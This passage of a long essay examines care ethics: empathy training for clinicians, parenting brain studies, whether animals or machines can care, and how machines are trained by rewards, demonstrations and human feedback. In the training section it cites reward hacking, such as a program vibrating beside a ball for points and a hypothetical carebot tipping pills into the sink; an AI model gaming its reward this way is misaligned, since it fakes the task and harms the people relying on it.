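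These tests are also narrower than the abilities that care ethicists describe. A man could be good at ignoring distracting arrows and still not notice that his wife is ill. The compassion rating comes closer to measuring a caring motive, but people rated their own feelings about a filmed stranger they would never have to look after. The analysis also didn't cover the period after the training ended.

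In an earlier experiment that Singer describes, volunteers who had practised sharing others' feelings felt worse when they watched films of people suffering. After they went on to practise compassion, their negative feelings returned to the starting level and their positive feelings increased. Singer concludes that "compassion fatigue" is the wrong name for what exhausts nurses and other carers, because the exhaustion comes from taking on other people's distress. This is a good reason to teach carers the difference between sharing distress and feeling compassion, but watching films in a laboratory is much easier than working on a ward for years, and understaffing can exhaust nurses whatever they feel.

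### Training doctors and nurses

Hospitals and medical schools mostly teach empathy through lectures, role play, discussion and feedback. Ngo, Sokolovic and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review identifying effective teaching methods and their combinations*, brought together 111 randomised trials with 11,111 doctors and medical students. They counted empathy as understanding a patient accurately and responding appropriately, and deliberately left out compassion. The overall effect was 0.50, but it varied with who judged the result:

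- When independent observers scored the doctors' conduct, or the doctors took a test of ability, the effect was about 0.7.
- When patients or others who had dealt with the doctors rated them, it was 0.24.
- When the doctors rated themselves, it was 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from no effect in the ten trials that relied on this.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that some courses may be "teaching to the test". If a course trains doctors to name a patient's feelings and the observer ticks a box for doing so, the score will go up whether or not patients feel better understood. But the team used only the most objective kind of measure from each trial, so the three figures come from different trials and do not show that the same doctors impressed observers more than patients.

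Self-reports were more positive in *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care* (Serna-Menor, Hervás-Pérez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies of practising staff, most of them nurses and doctors. Staff most consistently reported gains in their own empathy, compassion and confidence. Many studies also found better conduct, but patients and families reported improvement less often. The two reviews disagree about self-reports partly because Serna-Menor and colleagues included studies without random assignment and a wider range of outcomes. Both reviews suggest that patients notice less improvement than trained observers do.

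In one study, staff made more use of most of the trust-building techniques they had learned, but their patients did not clearly trust them more. Another study found no effect on the working relationship between staff and patients. These results matter because a patient may need months to decide whether a doctor means a reassuring phrase that can be learned in an afternoon.

Some gains also fade. Cancer Research UK tested a course in real consultations. A year after the course, staff had kept some of their new habits but expressed less empathy than just after it. In another study, patients on the trained wards were more satisfied at three months, but not at six. However, *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* cites a trial in Ethiopian treatment centres where medium-sized effects lasted three months. Most of the trials that Ngo and colleagues collected had no follow-up. Many of the studies in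 the newer review were also weak, and only three of the 19 trials that randomised individual staff had a low risk of bias.

Longer courses did not do reliably better than shorter ones. Ngo and colleagues ranked lectures combined with practice highest, though few studies tested that combination. In *The effectiveness of empathy training in health care*, Paulus and Meinken (2022) found a similar overall effect of 0.58 across 13 studies, and no method stood out.

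These measures would not help much with the case of Mr Jones, whose nurse argued for more morphine. An observer could score how warmly she spoke to him and how well she encouraged him to talk, but the score would not show whether she wanted him to get better for his own sake, or whether she was right to overrule the physician's doubts. A nurse who had learned to sound supportive might score highly while pressing for a dangerous dose.

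### Does empathy fall during medical school?

Supporters of such training often argue that doctors lose empathy as they qualify, but the evidence for this looks weaker than it once did. *Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?* reports that a 2011 review found a fall in empathy in 10 of 11 studies. By 2020 another review had found a fall in 14 of 30 studies, a rise in four, and no change or mixed results in the rest.

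Many of these studies compared first-year students with older ones at a single point in time, and the two groups may have differed from the start. The 13 studies that followed students over time had more consistent results. Ten found that empathy fell, according to *Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among Chinese medical students* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Li and colleagues followed 104 students at Fudan University for up to five years. Fifth-year students scored 11.57 points lower than first-year students on a questionnaire about empathy with patients, which is scored from 20 to 140. Their scores for empathy in everyday life did not change, so the decline seemed limited to empathy with patients.

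The drop of 11.57 points compares students of the same age in different years of the course, so it doesn't show how much one student's score would change during training. Older students scored higher, which offsets some or all of the drop as a student ages. By the study's figures, a student who was 19 in the first year and 22 in the fifth would lose about six points, while one who had turned 23 by the fifth would lose nothing. Also, most of those who answered the first survey were in the early years of the course, and the analysis left out everyone who replied only once.

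Other recent studies found little or no decline. At Leicester, Keshtkar, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?*, compared year groups and found that students who had started clinical work scored only 1.82 points lower on the same questionnaire. At the University of Navarra, Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues (2025), in *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training*, found that scores rose over six years in a class that had empathy workshops during its clinical placements. However, only about a third of the class took part, and without a comparison class it is unclear whether the workshops caused the increase. In *Empathy and Its Predictive Factors in Undergraduate Health Professional Students*, the average level stayed the same even though nearly half of the students gained empathy and nearly half lost it.

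So some students probably do lose empathy with patients, but a general decline is unproven. All of these studies also rely on students' reports about themselves. A first-year student can easily agree that doctors should try to see things from their patients' point of view. If she scores lower in her fifth year, after meeting patients, she might care less, or she might have a more realistic idea of how hard that is. The studies do not support the worry about moral deskilling either, because students get more chances to practise caring for patients once they start clinical work.

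### Does looking after a baby change the carer?

Ruddick's claim that the work of mothering shapes how people think has some support from brain research. In *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, Abraham, Hendler and colleagues (2014) studied 89 first-time parents. They were mothers who did most of the care, these mothers' male partners, who did less, and gay fathers raising a baby without a mother. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that the researchers filmed the parents with their babies and measured the parents' oxytocin, a hormone linked with nurturing and trust. They later scanned the parents' brains while the parents watched films of themselves with their babies and of other families.

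The mothers had a stronger response in areas that process emotion, including the amygdala, which helps detect what is important or threatening. Their male partners had a stronger response in areas used to work out what others think and intend. The fathers who were primary carers showed both patterns, and their amygdala was about as active as the mothers'. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on childcare had a stronger connection between the two systems. *Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role* also reports that biological and adoptive fathers did not differ in behaviour, hormones or brain activity, so a genetic tie to the child is unlikely to explain the fathers' responses.

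This fits the idea that anyone who does the work of caring can come to respond as a primary carer does. But the researchers scanned each parent only once, so they could not see anyone's brain change. Men whose brains already respond strongly to babies may be more likely to become primary carers. The primary-caregiving fathers also differed from the other men in other ways: they were gay and had gone to considerable trouble to become parents, as gay couples usually must. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*, from 2026, notes that this study design "has not been widely used".

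Later studies have scanned the same fathers more than once. *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which 16 fathers gained grey matter in some regions, including the amygdala, and lost it in others during the first months after the birth. *White matter microstructure organization across the transition to fatherhood* followed 38 fathers from before the birth and found changes in white matter, which connects brain regions. These studies show that fathers' brains change around this time, which a single scan could not, but they do not show that caring for the baby is the cause. New fathers also sleep less and worry more, and the white matter study did not measure how much time the men spent on daily care. A change in the amygdala also does not mean that a father has become better at telling why his baby is crying.

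The most direct test is to randomly assign some fathers to get more experience. Witte, de Moor and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of a Baby Carrier Intervention on Fathers' Sensitivity*, asked 41 first-time fathers to carry their babies in a soft carrier for at least six hours a week for three weeks, and 39 others to use a baby seat instead. When the babies were about eight months old, the two groups of fathers did not differ in sensitivity, involvement or hormone levels. On average, fathers in both groups had become less sensitive since the study began.

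Eighteen hours with a carrier is very little compared with what a primary carer does, and a study of 80 men could miss a small benefit. But 18 hours is about twice as long as the six visits of VIPP-SD, which do make parents more sensitive. One possible reason for the difference is that a father can carry a baby without paying attention to it, whereas in VIPP-SD somebody stops the film and asks him to look at what the baby did next.

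## Whether an animal or a machine could qualify as a carer

People disagree about whether a bonobo that embraces the loser of a fight, or a carebot that reminds a child to take her medicine, can care at all. Nobody doubted that the parents and nurses in the training studies could.

People often confuse three possible judgments about whether an animal or a machine is a carer. The agent may care, meaning that it wants someone else's good for their own sake and acts on this. It may take part in care by doing some of the work that meets a need, whatever its motive. Or it may imitate care by showing signs of a caring motive that it lacks. An agent can also take part in care while imitating it. For example, a man who phones a lonely widow to get at her savings only pretends to care about her, but his calls meet some of her need for company.

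Philosophers have proposed six main conditions for caring, though few require all six: concern for the other's good, feeling, having something at stake, understanding the particular other, accountability, and endorsing care as a value on reflection.

### Concern for the other's good

Held, Slote and most other care ethicists hold that caring requires a caring motive. Otherwise, a swindler who looked after a widow to get her money would count as caring for her. To show that an animal has a caring motive, researchers have to rule out other motives that would lead to the same behaviour.

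Some of the best evidence comes from apes that comfort the victims of fights. Clay and de Waal (2013), in *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, watched 36 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They recorded whether a bystander approached the victim after a fight and made friendly contact, such as an embrace. They paired 346 of these periods with similar periods without a fight. On average, contact came sooner after the fight in 53.5 per cent of pairs, and sooner in the period without a fight in 20.2 per cent.

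A bystander could have a selfish reason to console a victim, such as calming one that might attack it next, but Clay and de Waal found no convincing evidence of that. In *Bonobos Protect and Console Friends and Kin*, Palagi and Norscia (2013) found from ten years of observations that contact with a bystander made further attacks on the victim less likely. It is less certain that the contact soothes the victim. In Clay and de Waal's study, consoled victims scratched themselves, a sign of stress, about half as often as in quiet periods. But unconsoled victims did not clearly scratch more than usual, and the difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

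Chimpanzees may also console one another after a death. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) console a bereaved mother?* (2019) describes a chimpanzee called Moni, who received six kisses on the body on the day her infant died. Observers saw only 13 such kisses in about 130 hours of watching. The chimpanzees that gave her the most friendly contact had not been seen approaching her in this way during the previous month, so existing friendships do not explain the contact, but this is a single case.

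The motives of rodents are harder to establish. In a 2011 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason, 23 of 30 rats learned to open a tube that held a trapped cage mate, but only 5 of 40 learned to open it when no rat was trapped inside. Mice also free their cage mates, but *Helping-Like Behaviour in Mice Towards Conspecifics Constrained Inside Tubes* (2019) concludes that nobody knows whether they do it out of empathy, sociability or something else. In *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* (2019), mice spent more time inside tubes they had just opened than in a tube that was already open, so perhaps they mainly wanted to explore the tube.

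Mice also respond to an unconscious cage mate. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (2025) compared 12 mice that met an anaesthetised cage mate with nine that met a toy mouse. Only those with a real mouse spent extra time in the middle of the enclosure, and their attention helped to rouse it. In *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, Arakawa (2025) describes how mice in such experiments investigate the other's mouth and pull out its tongue, which looks like first aid, but he warns against reading human intentions into this. A mouse might investigate a cage mate that has become strangely still and wake it by accident.

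Ants show most clearly that effective help is poor evidence of concern. Matabele ants in Africa raid termite nests and carry their injured nestmates home, where other ants groom the wounds. Erik Frank and colleagues reported in 2018 that about 10 per cent of treated ants died within a day, compared with 80 per cent of those kept from treatment. In 2024 Frank's team reported that Florida carpenter ants bite off a nestmate's leg if the wound is on the thigh, but only clean a wound lower down. Yet a fixed response to the smell and position of a wound might explain all of this behaviour. The 2018 study supports this explanation, because ants that had lost five limbs got no help, apparently because they did not cooperate with their rescuers and not because the rescuers judged them hopeless.

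Benz-Schwarzburg argues that emotion motivates many animals' care and that they adapt it flexibly. This suggests that checking whether an animal changes its approach when its first attempt fails is a better test of care than counting rescues. If an ape's embrace did not calm a victim and the ape tried something else, its behaviour would be harder to explain without assuming that it was concerned for the victim.

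A carebot can have a patient's health as a goal, in the limited sense that it selects actions by their likely effect on her health. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could want her to be healthy. Helton (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* that a language model can provide care, such as comforting words, but cannot care about anyone for that person's own sake. She thinks these models lack consciousness, passions and deep values. One reader asked how she could be confident that they have no desires. Another replied that the functions a model learns to optimise explain its behaviour without any appeal to desires, and Helton agreed. She compared models to the human visual system, which learns and makes predictions without having desires.

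This comparison is weak. Neurons can in principle explain what people do, and people still have desires. A system that pursues a goal through many steps and changes its plan when a step fails is also more like a person who wants something than the visual system is. Helton's stronger argument is that desires require experiences such as pleasure and pain. If they do, a machine cannot have a caring motive unless it can feel.

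### Feeling

Care ethicists usually treat emotion as the source of caring. Wrage (2022), in *Caring animals and care ethics*, notes that they disagree about whether to call the relevant emotion sympathy or empathy, but agree that it involves feeling with another person and attending to that person's needs. She argues that many animals can do this, and bases her case on the philosopher Susana Monsó's account of "minimal moral empathy". An animal has it if:

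1. it can detect signs of distress in others;
2. detecting them reliably makes it distressed too;
3. its distress is about the other's distress; and
4. this distress includes an urge to approach and comfort the other.

Monsó does not require the animal to think about its own motives or judge that suffering is bad. But the third condition rules out an animal that is upset *when* another is upset but not upset *that* the other is upset. For example, a rat might free a squeaking cage mate just to stop the unpleasant noise.

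Wrage cites evidence that pigs, geese, chickens, mice and several other species catch distress from one another, and the primatologist Frans de Waal thinks empathy is probably as old as mammals and birds. This evidence supports the second condition much better than the third. Wrage infers that animals meet the third because they try to help instead of escaping, but the experiments with tubes show that an animal may approach another for several reasons. Her case is therefore stronger for apes than for mice.

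In *Care in the State of Nature*, Engster sets a lower standard. He counts any inner state that motivates concern for another's welfare as a caring disposition, including personal distress if it makes someone want to help. The rat that dislikes the noise might qualify under this definition. The definition seems too generous, because the rat, like the upset students in Batson's experiments, would be just as satisfied if it could leave the room.

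Most philosophers who deny that machines can care do so because they think machines have no feelings. In a 2025 book on care and new technologies, the philosopher Vanessa Nurock distinguishes "taking care of" someone from "caring about" them. (Tronto uses "taking care of" differently, to mean accepting responsibility.) According to *A.I. doesn't care*, Richard Brons's review of the book for Ethics of Care, Nurock thinks a robot can partly take care of someone by reminding them, monitoring them or giving out medicine. Caring about someone takes empathy, moral imagination and vulnerability, which Nurock thinks no machine can have. Her example is Meyko, a robot that reminds children to take their medicine. A child who takes it to please Meyko has attributed a parent's concern to a robot that does not care whether she gets well.

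Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, argue from embodiment, pointing out that a chatbot has no muscles to tense with fear, no pulse to quicken and no tears to cry. But someone whose whole body is paralysed may show almost none of these reactions and still care deeply about her children. Lott and Hasselberger could reply that she still has a living body, and that things can go well or badly for her. The argument would then depend much less on muscles and tears than on whether things can go well or badly for a machine.

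Requiring carers to have feelings could also exclude some people. An exhausted night nurse may feel nothing when the bell rings, but get up because she wants the patient to be comfortable. *Care Robots, Crises of Capitalism, and the Limits of Human Caring* (2021) warns critics of care robots against relying on an image of the ideal carer that excludes people. It is therefore safer to require that a carer be able to mind how someone is doing than to require a warm feeling with each caring act. The nurse meets this requirement, while the Meyko that Nurock describes does not. It remains open whether some future machine could mind in this sense.

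### Care without inner states

Meacham and Studley, in *Care is in the Air*, say that the usual answer to the question whether a robot can care is no, because robots lack emotions. They think the question should be whether a robot can help to create an "environment of care". In such an environment, one party's movements show attention to another's vulnerability, respond to it suitably, and give the other reason to expect that this will continue. Their argument has three steps:

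1. Nobody has direct access to anyone else's inner states.
2. People nevertheless form caring relations with one another, and with some animals that do not reflect on their own states.
3. So there is no reason in principle why a robot that makes the right movements could not help to create an environment of care.

Meacham and Studley also borrow an example from Merleau-Ponty. When a man shouts and waves his arms at you, his anger seems to be in the space between you rather than hidden in his head. They think care also exists in what passes between people, so a robot could contribute to it without being aware of doing so.

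The obvious objection to step 1 is that it concerns what people can know, while Nurock and Helton are concerned with what is actually there. The widow cannot see into her caller's mind, but it still matters to her whether he is after her money. Meacham and Studley answer that inner states may not play the main part in forming such relations, and that the person's experience of care is real. The comfort is real, but their own definition makes the caller's motive important, because the widow needs reason to expect that his attention will continue. If he is after her money, it will stop when her savings run out. With a robot, she would have to ask what its owner or maker intends to do next year.

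Meacham and Studley also point out that nurses often hide what they feel, so human care involves pretence too. However, pretending to be calm is different from pretending to be concerned. A frightened nurse who uses a soothing voice with a frightened child is usually doing it for the child's sake.

They report some evidence against treating the two kinds of relation alike. In brain-imaging studies, people responded to artificial displays of emotion much as they do to human ones, but more weakly, and dealing with an artificial partner did not activate areas thought to be involved in working out what other people think. Their later book chapter, *Could a Robot Care?* (2017), repeats this caveat but suggests that the response may change as robots become more common. These studies measure how people react to robots, so they cannot show whether a robot cares.

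The argument does support the limited conclusion that the way a machine moves and responds can make a patient's surroundings more or less caring, even if the machine feels nothing. To establish that the machine itself cares, Meacham and Studley would also have to show that a caring motive is unnecessary, and the widow's case counts against that.

### Something at stake

Shaun Respess understands empathy as a felt acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability. In *Care Norms and Carebots*, Respess (2026) argues that empathy lets people relate to someone's situation in more than a rational way, and prompts them to pay attention and act. Nurock likewise thinks that care depends on people recognising that each of them can be hurt. For example, a nurse who has been in pain has a reason, from her own experience, to take a patient's pain seriously.

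Animals easily meet this condition, since a bonobo can be injured, lose a relative or die. Machines are harder to classify. A carebot can run out of power or break, and in a sense it does badly when this happens. Helton compares this to a swimming pool, which does well when people can swim in it. The pool's "interests" come from its function and from what people want from it. Lott and Hasselberger make the same point when they say that software has no good of its own. Like Helton, they use this mainly to argue that people cannot be friends with an AI, because people cannot care for an AI for its own sake. It doesn't follow directly that an AI could not care for people.

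The idea that a carer must be vulnerable also has a well-known counterexample. Many religious people believe in a god who cannot be harmed but cares about everyone. They may be wrong that this god exists, but they do not seem to be contradicting themselves. If they are not, vulnerability explains how humans and other animals come to care but is not part of what caring is. The only stake a carer needs is that it matters to the carer how the cared-for is doing. This is the condition of concern again. Present machines may well fail it, but meeting it does not require being able to fall ill.

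### Understanding the particular other

Noddings, Held and most other care ethicists expect carers to attend to the particular person they are caring for. The son who filled his visits to his mother with exercises failed to do this.

Many animals treat individuals differently. Bonobos are more likely to console relatives and friends, and Wrage reports that prairie voles console their partners but not strangers. This shows that the animals recognise one another, but not that they understand what each one needs. Some of Wrage's other examples come closer to showing that understanding. Parents adapt to what their young can do, elephants have worked together to get an infant out of a ditch, and dolphins have held a dying companion afloat. The elephants responded to a particular difficulty that a gentle touch with the trunk would not have solved.

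A machine might be good at noticing needs without meeting the condition of concern. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) describes a proposed robot, the Utilibot, that would look after one person. It would start with a questionnaire about the user's medical history and habits, then continuously measure pulse, blood pressure and other signs, and gradually learn how changes in the home affect that user. It might detect an approaching heart attack long before the user's daughter did. But a person's pulse can also race because he is watching football or has just had a letter from his brother, so the robot would need to know much more about him to understand what he needs. Misselhorn also points out that the robot's designer does not address the user's privacy.

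Coeckelbergh (2015), in *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity*, doubts that machines will acquire enough of the know-how that people learn with their bodies. He may be right about skills such as turning a frail patient in bed. But since sensitivity doesn't depend on any particular mechanism, an argument about bodies can't show in advance that a machine lacks it. We have to test for it, and the next section describes some of the tests.

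### Accountability

Adults who care for someone have to answer for what they do. A nurse who gives the wrong dose may have to explain the mistake, and she may apologise, lose her job or change how she works. People don't hold chimpanzees accountable in this way, so strictly requiring carers to be accountable would exclude animals.

Wrage replies that the ethics of care is mainly concerned with responsibility for what happens next, which means continuing to respond to someone who depends on you. She describes a study of marmosets, small monkeys that help to raise others' young. The helpers did more when they were alone with the infants than when others were watching, which the researchers took as a sign of real concern rather than an attempt to impress the group. It also suggests that the helpers were sensitive to the absence of other help, which is one of the sources of responsibility that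 Tronto describes.

The example of young children also supports Wrage's view. A four-year-old who brings her crying brother his blanket cares about him, though nobody would hold her fully accountable if she brought the wrong one. Caring therefore does not require full accountability, although a person does need to be accountable before anyone leaves them in sole charge of a baby.

Meacham and Studley think responsibility is the hardest of Tronto's four elements for a machine to meet. They see no conflict between their view and the other three, attentiveness, competence and responsiveness. But a responsible agent must probably be open to sanction, and it is hard to see how anyone could sanction something that has no concern for its own continued existence. One reply they consider is that a robot could behave responsibly without any inner sense of obligation, though they admit that most people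 might not call this responsibility. Another is that care might not require responsibility at all, as long as the robot is predictable enough for people to rely on it.

Predictability is not enough to make a machine a responsible carer. A medicine pump may be more predictable than any nurse, but when it fails, the patient cannot ask it for an explanation or an apology. Tronto's responsible carer also takes on needs that nobody assigned to her, which a carebot that did only what everyone expected would not do.

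Misselhorn reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a moral machine with a chess program. The program takes in the position on the board and selects a move its designers did not choose for it. A machine could likewise take in the morally relevant facts and select an action by moral criteria. She calls such a machine a functional moral agent. Full moral agents also have consciousness, free will and the ability to reflect on and justify their reasons. A functional agent has none of these, so she thinks it cannot bear responsibility and counts as moral only in the context of human moral practice.

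So a functional moral agent might make good decisions for a patient, but somebody else would have to be responsible for those decisions. Nurock worries that nobody will be, because when a complex system causes harm, people can blame the algorithm, the company or each other until responsibility seems to disappear. She wants people to accept responsibility in advance, as a commitment to maintain the relations that prevent harm. For a carebot, this would at least mean that the family knows whom to call when something goes wrong, and that this person has the power to change how the carebot works.

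### Reflective endorsement

Held requires a caring person to consciously recognise the value of care, which would exclude every animal. Noddings demands less of human beings, since she values natural caring, but she holds that animals are incapable of ethical caring because they cannot decide to help when they do not feel like it.

Wrage accepts that this difference is real but denies that it makes natural caring non-moral. She quotes Kristin Andrews and Lori Gruen, who warn that people overintellectualise human morality if they look only at its most impressive examples. Much of it consists of small things, such as being glad for a friend who has found a job. Wrage adds that reflection can even spoil an act of care. If a father has to consider whether helping his crying daughter is justified before he picks her up, he has had "one thought too many", a phrase she traces to Bernard Williams.

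Clay and de Waal's results fit her view. Young bonobos consoled victims more often than adults did, which would be surprising if consolation depended on advanced thinking that develops with age. Bonobos reared by their mothers also consoled more than orphans did, though only six were mother-reared and all six were young.

Held also argues that human care differs from animal care because human mothers shape language and culture and bring up children to be moral, while animals have no consciously chosen moral aims. Wrage replies that young animals also learn rules from their elders, such as how to play fairly, and that in many human societies parents mostly follow the customs of their group. If caring required conscious moral aims, many good human parents would not qualify as carers either.

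This reply is convincing for individual carers, since it would be unfair to ask more reflection of a bonobo than of a grandmother who gets up for a sick child. But Held refuses to identify care with evolved behaviour mostly because she doesn't want facts about how people behave to settle how they should behave. Engster reports that in 2002 she warned against subordinating "the normative to the natural". An animal can care without anyone having to treat its way of caring as a model. Engster accepts this. He thinks evolution gave people a strong disposition to care, but one that favours relatives and those who help them, and that moral theory has to extend it.

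Reflection allows carers to correct their own partiality. A nurse can notice that she responds faster to patients who remind her of her family, and decide to change. A vole that consoles only its partner almost certainly cannot notice this about itself or decide to act differently. Concern is enough for caring, even without reflection, but a carer that cannot reflect has no way to discover that it has been leaving someone out.

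A language model, by contrast, can write a thoughtful defence of care as a value and list the faults in a nursing home's routine. Misselhorn thinks functional moral agents follow norms without questioning them, but the greater problem is that such a defence need not reflect anything the model wants, since a con man could write it too. One of Coeckelbergh's criteria for good care is that people find it meaningful to give, and a written argument does not show that its author does.

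### Respess's assessment of carebots

Respess judges carebots by three practices from Hamington's account of good care: humble inquiry, inclusive connection and responsive action.

Humble inquiry means finding out about the widower's situation without assuming that you already understand it. Respess says human carers draw on their experience with other people and work out with the person what the situation means. Robots seem to lack the awareness of themselves and others that this requires, though Respess thinks it "not completely implausible" that they could one day reflect on themselves and learn from such exchanges. A carebot could ask the widower why he no longer cooks. It would do better if it could also learn from his answer that he has plenty of food but cannot bear to eat alone.

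Inclusive connection is the hardest of the three for a machine. Robots can smile, make eye contact and change their tone of voice, and many older users try to help a robot that seems lost. Respess argues that these appearances are not connection. If they were, he says, people might have to approve of care from a sociopath who had learned the right expressions. He accepts that some human carers become too engrossed, for example in psychotherapy, and that an impartial machine might help somewhat.

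Responsive action requires a carer to improvise as the relationship changes. Respess thinks carebots are limited here because they lack the habits people build through continuous physical experience, and have a poor grasp of the social systems that make care harder for some groups to get. For instance, recipes will not help the widower much if his benefits have stopped. Respess thinks developers could improve this, but they would need to train robots in a way closer to how people learn.

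Respess proposes that carers admit carebots as apprentices, with people on the front line deciding what counts as good care. He adds that these carers have no duty to train their possible replacements. The comparison fits in that an apprentice can do real work under someone who knows more and takes the blame. It fits less well in that human apprentices usually become qualified, and Respess doubts that carebots ever will. Some of his criteria are also harder to apply than others. Observers can test whether a machine asks good questions and adjusts its help, but they cannot test in the same way whether it feels a connection. A carebot might therefore one day pass every practical test and still not qualify as a carer on his account.

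### Three verdicts

If concern, some capacity to mind how the other is doing, and enough understanding to help are necessary for caring, the cases come out like this:

| Agent | Does it care? | Does it take part in care? | Does it imitate care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonobo consoling a friend | Probably | Yes | No sign of it |
| Rat freeing a cage mate | Possibly | Yes | No sign of it |
| Ant treating a wound | No good evidence | Yes, very effectively | No |
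| Carebot that lifts patients and gives reminders | No | Yes | Only if its makers give it signs of concern |
| Chatbot that comforts someone | Probably not | Yes, when it helps | Yes, if it has no concern behind its words |

Held thinks that machines cannot replace most caring labour, because it is relational from the start. Even if she is right, machines can take part in that labour. A hoist that protects a care assistant's back also leaves her free to talk to the patient she is moving. Such machines are useful whether or not they care, so designers do not need to make them appear to care.

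The verdict on chatbots is the least certain. It depends on two assumptions, that chatbots have no experiences and that caring requires them, and philosophers dispute both. Someone who thinks that having stable goals is enough for wanting another's good could reach a different verdict without believing that chatbots feel anything.

A machine can imitate care without lying. Nurock observes that people who act "as if" usually know they are pretending, whereas machines do not pretend. They carry out a program, and people read concern into it. Any blame for misleading the child with the medicine therefore belongs to the people who designed the robot to seem fond of her.

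Imitated care can still comfort people who know it is imitated. Coghlan (2021), in *Robots and the Possibility of Humanistic Care*, assumes that robots will not be conscious in the foreseeable future, and argues that only humans can give the deepest kind of care, in which one person shares their humanity with another who is suffering. But he thinks a sufficiently humanlike robot might *express* this care, and that a patient might find the expression comforting. A letter from a dying mother works in a similar way, since it can comfort her daughter without her believing that the letter itself has feelings. The difference is that the mother meant what she wrote, whereas a patient whose carebot tells him that he matters can fairly ask whether anyone means it.

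## How machines are trained and tested at the tasks of caring

Engineers already train machines to do some of a carer's work, and other people can test how well they do it, whether or not a machine can care about anyone. This section starts with training because a system tends to become good at whatever its designers can measure, and much of caring is hard to measure.

### Rewards, goals and preferences

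*Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes three ways of getting a machine to do what people want. The oldest is reinforcement learning, which dates from the late 1970s and early 1980s. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each combination of situation and action. The program then learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that maximize the total reward it can expect.

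The points often fail to capture what the designer wanted. In the 1990s, David Andre and Astro Teller gave a football-playing program a small reward for taking possession of the ball. The program learned to vibrate beside the ball, which counted as taking possession many times a second. Children find such loopholes too. When the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, she began forcing water on him so that he would need to go more often.

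Christian compares this arrangement to a manager setting incentives for a subordinate. Parents also use rewards, but only occasionally, and in a family the carer sets them. To train a carebot this way, somebody has to write a formula in advance that covers everything the cared-for person needs. A carebot that earned a point for every empty pill cup could score well by tipping the pills into the sink.

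Around 2000, researchers developed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what a person does, works out which reward function would explain it, and then acts to maximize that reward itself. A Stanford team that included Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used the method to teach a model helicopter to do stunts. Expert pilots demonstrated the stunts, and the program inferred what the pilots were trying to do.

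This comes closer to caring, because the program takes on someone else's goal, much as Noddings's teacher finds that she wants her student to solve his problem. Christian also compares the program to 18-month-olds, who will help an adult trying to open a door with full hands. However, people can only demonstrate what they can at least attempt, which is a serious limit for someone who cannot get out of bed. People also need help they never ask for. A program that infers a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour will help him gamble.

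The third method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, came from a 2017 collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. The researchers wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define with a formula or demonstrate with a joystick but easy to recognise. A person watched pairs of short clips of the robot and chose the one in each pair that was closer to a backflip. The robot learned to do one after a few hundred choices, which took about an hour.

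Companies then applied the method to language. Paid raters choose the better of two answers, and developers use the choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts which answers raters will prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. (Anthropic trains its model Claude with a related method called Constitutional AI, which relies partly on an AI's feedback guided by written principles.)

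This training resembles responsiveness, since it depends on how people react to the answers. But most of those people are raters, not the person who needs help. Christian says that the user gets whatever a focus group would most approve of. A widow who writes to a chatbot when she cannot sleep may want a quite different answer.

### Saying no, and becoming unnecessary

Carers sometimes have to say no to someone for that person's own good, and Christian suggests four possible justifications. The carer may have goals that conflict with the person's, like a parent who does not want a child to be electrocuted. The person may be grateful later. Some of the person's goals may matter more than others. Or some things may be good for the person regardless of what they want.

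Chatbots refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb or defrauding someone. These refusals mainly protect other people. The father who took his daughter's car keys after she had been drinking was protecting her too. To protect a user well in this way, a machine would need sound judgement about what is good for that user. A rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question knows very little about what is good for the stranger. Relying on the user's future gratitude is also risky, because nobody can check it at the time.

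Christian also argues that true care helps people to look after one another and, where possible, to stop needing care. He illustrates this with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live alone in small rooms, a machine meets all their bodily needs, and they have lost the ability to support each other. Training on preferences does little to help developers build this kind of care into a machine, because a rater can see whether an answer is kind and clear, but not whether the user copes better six months later. Developers could reward better coping instead, but they would have to follow users for six months to measure it.

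Some users want a chatbot to help them need it less. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) drew on the ethics of care to study 17 young adults in the United States, aged 20 to 25, with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. The participants designed imaginary chatbots for situations such as a quarrel or a first appointment with a therapist. They wanted help preparing to talk to other people, and several wanted the chatbot to do less as their own skills improved. One suggested that it should stop answering when she kept asking the same question. These opinions are all about imaginary chatbots, and she might feel differently if a real one stopped answering her.

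### Five questions to ask about a system

Tronto's phases have influenced the design of care robots, notably in the work of Aimee van Wynsberghe, which Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*. The phases can also help people judge a finished system. The first four questions below follow the phases in order, and the fifth reflects Christian's concern with what happens to people over time.

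| Question | What counts as evidence | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Does it notice needs that nobody has stated? | Tests in which people leave a need unsaid, with a count of misses and false alarms | Replies that repeat what the user wrote |
| Who answers for it? | A named person with the power to change the system, and a record of repairs | An apology from the chatbot, or a company's statement of values |
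| Does the help work? | A change in the need itself, compared with people who got other help or none | High marks for how caring a reply sounds |
| Does it change with the response? | Different help when the same person reacts differently | Proof that the person did as the machine told them |
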